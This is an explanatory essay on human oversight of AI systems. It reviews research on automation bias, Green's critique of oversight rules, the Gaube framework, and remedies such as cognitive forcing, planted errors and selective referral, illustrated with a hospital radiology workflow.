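Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are also building rules for government AI, with measures that include human review. Spatola worries that lawmakers will assume a person who is present is also exercising judgement. In his own research, tools that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, after which people were less able to detect even obvious errors. If this also happens to government reviewers, an agency that tested them in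 their first week would overestimate how many errors they would catch a year later. He recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green, the best-known critic of such rules, surveyed 41 policies and found three main approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

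Green argues that all three depend on people reliably judging an algorithm's advice and correcting its mistakes, which the evidence suggests they can't do. His second criticism is that if oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. An agency can answer complaints about errors by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official may become a moral crumple zone when something goes wrong. The public could then be worse off than with no rule, because the agency might not have bought the algorithm without the promise of oversight.

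Green proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the algorithm. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, since under most existing rules an agency names an overseer and critics have to show that the overseer fails.

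The first criticism is well supported as a claim that people usually oversee algorithms badly, but too strong as a claim that they can't do better. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who had money at stake and immediate feedback rejected about twice as many wrong answers as the control group did.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the rule. An agency that wanted to save money might have bought the same algorithm and employed no overseer. Comparing similar agencies in places with and without such rules would help, although people in places that pass these rules may already be more worried about algorithms.

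### What the critics of Green can say

Overseers do sometimes catch serious errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who used a risk score to screen calls to an American child protection hotline. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, and workers were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. However, the workers also had information from the caller, so the study doesn't show how people would do with a score they couldn't check independently.

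Courts can also disregard a human overseer who contributes nothing to a decision. Europe's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Green worries that an organisation could avoid the restriction by having someone sign off on its automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The ruling makes a nominal overseer less useful as a legal defence, at least in cases that reach a court.

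Removing oversight would leave nobody to notice when a system faces conditions that were rare in its training, or to listen to an applicant who says that her file contains somebody else's debt. Green's alternative also has drawbacks. Public review takes time, and until it ends officials keep making decisions by hand, with errors of their own. Approval before adoption would also miss a system that gets worse later, so somebody would still have to monitor it.

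The first stage of Green's proposal would still allow human oversight wherever an agency had evidence that it works. He and his critics could agree on a test, such as planting errors to see whether overseers catch them. They would still disagree about what to do when nobody has run such a test. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until someone had, whereas Article 14 doesn't require this.

### A framework for oversight that works

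Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and they try to describe what effective oversight would involve. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields. They define human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight needs people who monitor the system and intervene. Gaube and colleagues judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so an organisation can't show that its oversight is effective just by showing that it has appointed somebody.

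The framework separates two layers. The task layer contains the work, including the AI system, its users and their organisation. The oversight layer contains the people who watch over that work, along with their tools, duties and working conditions. One person can have a role in both. A radiologist who uses an AI tool to read a scan belongs to the task layer, and she is also doing oversight when she corrects the tool's output. This is efficient, but when hurry makes her careless, it affects both her use of the tool and her oversight of it.

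Oversight takes place on at least three levels: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of many outputs together, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. The abilities to override and stop in Article 14 fit real-time oversight best, while its duty to detect anomalies often requires systemic oversight.

To monitor a system successfully, overseers need the right information and must detect and interpret it correctly. They can intervene successfully only if they are able to act and a workable intervention exists. These conditions help identify why oversight failed. A doctor who signs a denial without opening the patient's file lacks information, while the operator in the Tempe crash had a view of the road but wasn't looking at it. The case manager with the 1% target may have fully understood the problem but lacked the freedom to act. Training would address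 few of these failures.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three forms of effectiveness, which they consider increasingly demanding. In handover, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person relies on the system just enough that the two together do better than either alone. This order doesn't hold for every task, since taking over a car in three seconds is surely harder than spotting a wrong date in a letter.

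Which form an organisation aims for makes a practical difference. The earlier overseer caught 30 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 outputs but spoiled about 48 correct ones. She detects errors, but there is no synergy, because the decisions become less accurate. Yet if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, she cuts the total harm from 500 units to about 248. Since Article 14 aims to "prevent or minimise" risks, harm seems the better measure of whether oversight is effective in its sense, so an organisation that demanded synergy would be wrong to dismiss her.

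The framework includes a template for recording who monitors what and who can intervene. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore uncover gaps on paper, but nobody has yet compared organisations that use it with ones that don't, so whether it reduces harm is unknown.

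### Overseeing a head-scan tool

Their medical example is a tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding. It highlights suspicious areas, estimates the probability of a bleed, and can move urgent scans up the radiologists' list. Its known weaknesses include blurred images, changes left by earlier surgery, and scanners or patients unlike those in its training data.

Suppose the hospital replaces a scanner and the tool begins to miss small bleeds. At the real-time level, a radiologist sees a bleed that the tool didn't flag, writes the correct report and alerts the emergency team. This protects the patient, but the radiologist may think the tool has just made an ordinary mistake.

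At the systemic level, senior radiologists and safety officers review alert rates, corrections and incident reports every week or month. They can see that the misses began when the new scanner arrived, but only if radiologists reported the misses and someone recorded which scanner took each image. They can restrict the tool to the old scanners, suspend it or ask the supplier to retrain it. At the compliance level, auditors or regulators check whether the hospital is using the tool within its approved purpose, and a regulator can require changes or withdraw the tool's certification.

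The example also shows why real-time oversight is not enough, however careful the radiologist is. If the tool sorts the list and misses a bleed, the scan stays in the ordinary queue, and she may not open it for hours. She would then find the bleed and correct the record, but too late to prevent the delay. To prevent such delays, the hospital would have to change how it manages the queue, for example by having someone glance at every emergency scan as it arrives or by setting a maximum wait for scans that the tool classifies as normal.

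## What reduces human error in overseeing AI

Limiting how long scans that the tool labels normal can wait protects patients whose scans nobody has opened, but it doesn't help a radiologist judge the scan in front of her. Other remedies change what she sees on the screen, how work reaches her, or how her employer trains and treats her. Much of the evidence for them comes from airports, cockpits and mammography, and researchers have tested few of them with current language models.

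### Explanations

Designers often add explanations to an AI's answers to reduce over-reliance, expecting people to notice when the reasoning is bad. In most experiments, people who saw explanations accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answers, or more.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) attribute overreliance to the effort of checking the AI. In the earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people did neither. Suppose an overseer thinks the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and that catching an error is worth an hour of her time. A check is then worth 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes to her. She will skip a check that takes three minutes, but it becomes worth doing if an explanation cuts it to one minute.

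The researchers tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half also saw the AI's route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighting didn't reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it did in the largest, which are slow to solve but where a crossed wall is still fairly easy to spot. In later experiments, easier explanations and higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

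In these mazes, a wrong answer always came with a visibly wrong explanation. But a language model can generate a fluent justification for a wrong diagnosis, and checking that justification may take as long as making the diagnosis. For a draft note, a better explanation would link each sentence to the moment in the recording it came from, so the doctor could check a doubtful sentence in seconds. The links wouldn't help her notice what the note left out.

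### Stated uncertainty

A system can also show the overseer how likely each answer is to be right, so she knows where to spend her time. In an experiment described in *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Written explanations made no significant difference.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with the AI less and got more questions right, though they still followed some wrong answers. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and listed expressions of doubt among the promising remedies, along with explanations designed to help people check answers and an AI's criticism of its own answer.

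Displaying an AI system's uncertainty takes little effort, but it helps only if the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If answers marked as 90% certain are right only 70% of the time, the display leads the overseer to overlook errors. A hospital, for example, would have to compare confidence with accuracy on its own patients, and do so again after each update.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

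An overseer who sees the AI's answer first may never form her own view. "Cognitive forcing" designs counter this, for example by making her commit to an answer before she sees the AI's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The forcing designs made people either answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and some worked without AI.

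| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who used forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. It also brought no overall gain. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, which cancelled most of the benefit. Forcing therefore makes most sense where missing an AI error is much worse than overriding a correct answer.

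People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An employer who chose software based on staff preference could easily pick the version that lets more errors through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which the most effective designs are often the most frustrating.

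Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors are better at noticing a failing system if they decide before they see the AI's answer. The 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. During the study, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none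 of the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who decided before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. With only 24 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that making people decide first helped. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

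People who decided first gave unaided answers that stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Some evidently gave up correct answers because the failing AI gave different ones.

Recording doctors' first answers is useful even if it doesn't improve individual decisions, because an organisation could use the information that these doctors discarded. Suppose doctors working alone are right 75% of the time (an illustrative figure). If the AI is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs, the two would agree on about 70% of cases, but if the AI is always wrong, they would agree on only 25%. Someone counting disagreements across a department could notice that drop within days, even if no single doctor trusted her own judgement enough to report a problem.

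### Three months with an oversight interface

Most of these experiments lasted under an hour, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

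The tutors soon found the work repetitive and could not see whether their feedback changed anything. In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could filter conversations, save them, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback to change the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

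Tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. They remained unsure whether their work mattered, because the assistant had changed only once. They also noticed they were giving contradictory feedback and asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can't supply one, because somebody in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave.

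The study measured how the work felt to the tutors, not how many errors they caught. The tutors received all the changes at once and had only about three weeks to use them, and there was no comparison group without the changes. A filter could reduce safety if tutors use it to avoid dull conversations that contain serious mistakes. The best supported lesson is probably that overseers need to hear what happened to their reports, which several tutors asked for in both workshops.

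### Planted errors

Airports routinely use planted errors. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. This gives her practice and feedback, lets her employer estimate her miss rate, and means she sees threats more often.

*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) provides the best laboratory support for that last effect. Short bursts of searching with frequent targets and full feedback made people more willing to report a target, and they remained so when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

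The earlier overseer, who had a d′ of 2 and considered a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, caught about 4 of the 10 real errors in 1,000 outputs. Suppose her employer adds 40 outputs with planted errors, which raises prevalence from 1% to almost 5%. If she adjusts fully to the new rate, she will catch about 7 of the 10 real errors, but her false alarms will rise from about 16 to about 89 because her criterion has shifted while her sensitivity is unchanged. Feedback might separately improve her sensitivity.

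Planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is difficult in medical text. *RadMatch* (2026) put errors into radiology reports and had four radiologists search for them. Every error was meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists considered 71% of the invented findings they logged insignificant. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged 4.2 on average, so they missed some even though they knew to look for errors. A hospital that plants errors its doctors consider trivial would learn little about how well they catch dangerous ones.

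*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for scientific work. The tester establishes the right answer independently, changes one thing, and compares how well people find the change under neutral instructions and when explicitly asked to audit. An overseer who finds it only when asked to audit probably has the skill but doesn't look for errors unprompted. One who misses it both times needs better information or training. The procedure comes from a case in organic chemistry, and nobody has validated it for patient care.

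Planted errors take time to write and check. They could also hurt somebody, so the software has to remove each one before anyone can act on it. Staff may resent the tests if managers use the results to punish them.

### Breaks, rotation and attention monitoring

Breaks help counter the vigilance decrement, the decline in performance as people keep watching. EU aviation rules normally limit cabin baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. In *Rest Is Best* (2015), Helton and Russell found that people recovered more from a watching task if they rested than if they switched to another task. Rotating people to other duties may therefore help less than letting them rest, though it costs less.

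With a 20-minute limit and 10 minutes off, it takes three people to keep two screens staffed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI agents rotate and be trained to recognise their own fatigue, but no trial supports either measure in that setting. The airport's exact numbers don't necessarily apply to someone who reads documents at her own pace.

Driver monitoring detects inattention instead of trying to prevent it. A camera follows the driver's eyes, and the car warns her if she looks away too long. The EU has required a distraction warning system in all new cars sold there since July 2026. These warnings would address a failure like the one in Tempe, but not the test-track crashes in which drivers were looking at the obstacle.

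Drivers can also learn to satisfy the monitor. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reported that 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for about a month learned to respond quickly to its reminders. The institute warned that this didn't necessarily make them more attentive.

An office could measure how long each document stays open or where an overseer looks, but neither measure shows that the overseer checked effectively. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks while researchers recorded their gaze and bodily signals. Many were highly confident even though they missed defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

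### Second readers

In many European countries, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, which is expensive. As with the two-person check on face matches, a second reader helps most if she makes different mistakes from the first.

An AI agent can serve as the second reader who checks for errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments that a team of AI agents ran with a human scientist. The scientist caught 12% of the agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Agents often found problems in code and logs, while the scientist more often noticed that a result made no physical sense. The agents also corrected the scientist, who once said that the team had collected no data when the files were already on the disk.

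The scientist may still have been necessary even if she caught only a small share of the errors, since the errors only she could see may have been the important ones. These figures also leave out any errors that both she and the agents missed.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Selective referral sends an overseer only the outputs that a system is unsure about, which saves her attention. In the earlier example, a 95% accurate system made 50 errors in every 1,000 outputs. It marked 100 of those outputs as uncertain, and they contained 30 of the errors. An overseer who reads only those 100 encounters an error in 30% of them instead of 5%, which should make her more willing to report one. But nobody reads the other 900, which contain 20 errors.

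She now sees a tenth as many cases, nearly all of them difficult, and may lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like. Her quota can't rise tenfold, because difficult cases take longer. Having her review a random sample of the confident outputs as well would show whether the system's confidence is still justified and keep her familiar with ordinary cases. But it would also bring back some of the problem of catching rare errors, because only about 2% of those outputs are wrong.

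The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish breast screening trial that combined selective referral with second readers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång et al., 2023) reports on about 80,000 women randomly assigned to ordinary double reading or to screening in which AI scored each mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores and two read those with the highest. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

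The difference in cancers found was of borderline statistical significance, but the reduction in workload was clear. A person read every mammogram in the trial, so it doesn't support skipping human review of high-confidence outputs. The trial also used a specialised image classifier, which gives a usable risk score more readily than a language model that writes prose.

### Training and practice

Telling people that an AI system makes mistakes often doesn't stop them from following its bad advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even when told that the system was unreliable.

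Letting overseers experience failures during training works better than only warning them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with a program that diagnosed faults. Some saw the program make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked more of the relevant information, but still less than they should have, and the training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison with overseers of a language model over several months.

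Such training could also make people too suspicious if every exercise contains a failure, so some exercises should contain only correct outputs. The training should teach a specific check for each kind of error. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* who ran general checks were already making an effort, so more warnings would probably not have helped them.

Overseers can practice without the AI to counter fading skill. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. A radiologist could similarly read some scans with the AI switched off. If she reads one scan in ten this way and each takes twice as long, her work takes 10% more time. This also gives the hospital a measure of unaided performance, which it needs to tell whether the AI is helping. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that deciding before seeing the AI's answer may preserve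 skill too, and this would have less of a downside because the AI still checks her answer. Neither form of practice has been tested in a long trial with people who oversee AI.

### Time, authority and reporting

If an employer has allocated an overseer's time to other work, better software can't give her that time back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that people who had longer to consider each case were less anchored to the AI's wrong predictions. Giving people more time when the AI was unsure worked better than giving every case the same amount. The decisions in the experiment took seconds, so it can't show how many minutes someone needs to review a medical report.

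Protected time only helps if people use it to check the AI's outputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking overseers for a reason when they accept an output, not only when they reject one, and auditing a sample of agreements. Overseers who had to give a reason for every agreement would soon repeat a stock phrase, so the requirement probably makes sense only for important decisions. An audit requires no extra work from the overseer and can show whether she accepted outputs that a careful reader would have rejected.

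Giving overseers the authority to stop work addresses cases where they see a problem but don't act. Toyota's factories have long let workers stop the production line when they find a defect. For an AI system, a useful rule would specify who may switch it off and include a promise that nobody will be punished for an honest false alarm. The main drawback is that stopping the system interrupts work. No experiment has shown how many AI errors such a rule prevents, and a written promise will do little to reassure staff if the last person who stopped the system got a bad appraisal for it.

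Incident reporting lets one person's discovery protect others. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. Managers can misread the number of reports, though. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson found that better-led hospital nursing teams reported more medication errors, apparently because their members felt safe enough to admit them. If reports about a hospital's AI tool double after the hospital promises not to punish anyone, the tool has not necessarily become worse.

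### Checking AI-written radiology reports

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft chest X-ray reports. A radiologist has seven hours a day to check 100 of them against the images, or 4.2 minutes each. One hundred reports a day is realistic, since *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* says that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than that on average.

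*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reports that readers in a large study noted missed findings in 18.5% of their evaluations of AI reports and 17.8% of their evaluations of radiologists' reports. Because errors of some kind are common, the radiologist's main difficulty is spotting the rare, dangerous omission among many small problems.

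A cheap automatic check could come before human review. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues planted errors in a set of 200 reports. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors, senior radiologists 89.3%, and less senior doctors 80.0%. The model took 3.5 seconds and cost 3 cents per report, so checking the day's reports would cost about $3. But a check that reads only the text can't detect when an otherwise consistent report omits a nodule visible in the image.

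A hospital that uses AI to check radiology reports should limit the warnings it shows radiologists. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), a model flagged 90 of 638 reports, but 44 of those flags were minor and only six were critical. Hiding the minor ones would cut a radiologist's warnings from 14 a day to about seven.

To catch omissions, a radiologist would look at the image and record her own findings before the AI's draft appears. If this adds a minute per report, doing it for every report would take 100 minutes a day. The hospital could instead require it for 30 reports, including emergency cases and a random sample of the rest. Two reports a day would also contain planted errors, mostly omissions that other radiologists had agreed were dangerous.

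| Added work | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Recording her own findings first, 30 reports | 30 |
| Following up 7 warnings, at a minute each | 7 |
| Reading 2 reports with planted errors | 8 |
| Total | 45 |

Two remedies conflict here, because deciding first is supposed to make her check more carefully but leaves less time for checking. If the quota stays at 100, she has 3.75 minutes for each report instead of 4.2, and she may start to tick "no findings" just to open the draft. To keep 4.2 minutes, the hospital would have to cut the quota to 89. If it can't afford that, it should require first answers for fewer reports, because rushed first answers are a poor check and don't provide useful data.

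The hospital might try to recover the time by letting drafts through unread when the system is confident in them. That would conflict with the random sample, which checks whether the system's confidence is still justified. As a compromise, the hospital could shorten the review of those drafts and keep the sample.

Every week, someone other than the radiologist should compare her first answers with the drafts, broken down by scanner and type of patient, and that person should have the authority to suspend the tool. After 50 working days, the hospital would also have results from 100 planted errors, enough to roughly estimate her miss rate. Nobody has tested this combination. The hospital could first introduce it in half of its reading rooms and compare the errors that later examinations reveal between the two groups of rooms.

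### When safety should not depend on a person

In some tasks, no realistic improvement would make human oversight reliable enough. Suppose an AI system makes a potentially fatal error in one output in 100, and a hospital will tolerate such an error reaching a patient in at most one output in 10,000. The overseer can miss at most 1% of the errors. The mammogram radiologists missed 30% of cancers at a similar prevalence, and they were experts who cared about the result. Breaks, training and planted errors might halve that miss rate, but they are very unlikely to reduce it to 1%.

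The hospital would do better to change the task. A pump can block any dose above a fixed limit, no matter who approved it. Prescribing software can check each new drug against the patient's recorded allergies, so that an allergy missing from a note does less harm. An AI agent can work on a copy of a database, without permission to delete the original. The copy also makes it easier for a person to take over, because they can discard it and start again.

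Developers already limit how long agents run on their own to some extent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. However, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results, so people often still have to catch any mistakes after a short run.

Fixed limits also have drawbacks. A few patients need an unusually high dose, and a doctor who often has to bypass the limit will learn to do it without thinking. Designers also make mistakes and can't foresee every failure. Human oversight can't deal with every risk either, so Gaube and colleagues treat it as one layer of a larger risk management system. An overseer is most useful for problems that nobody anticipated, and she has more attention for them if a dose limit or an allergy check has already dealt with the predictable ones.
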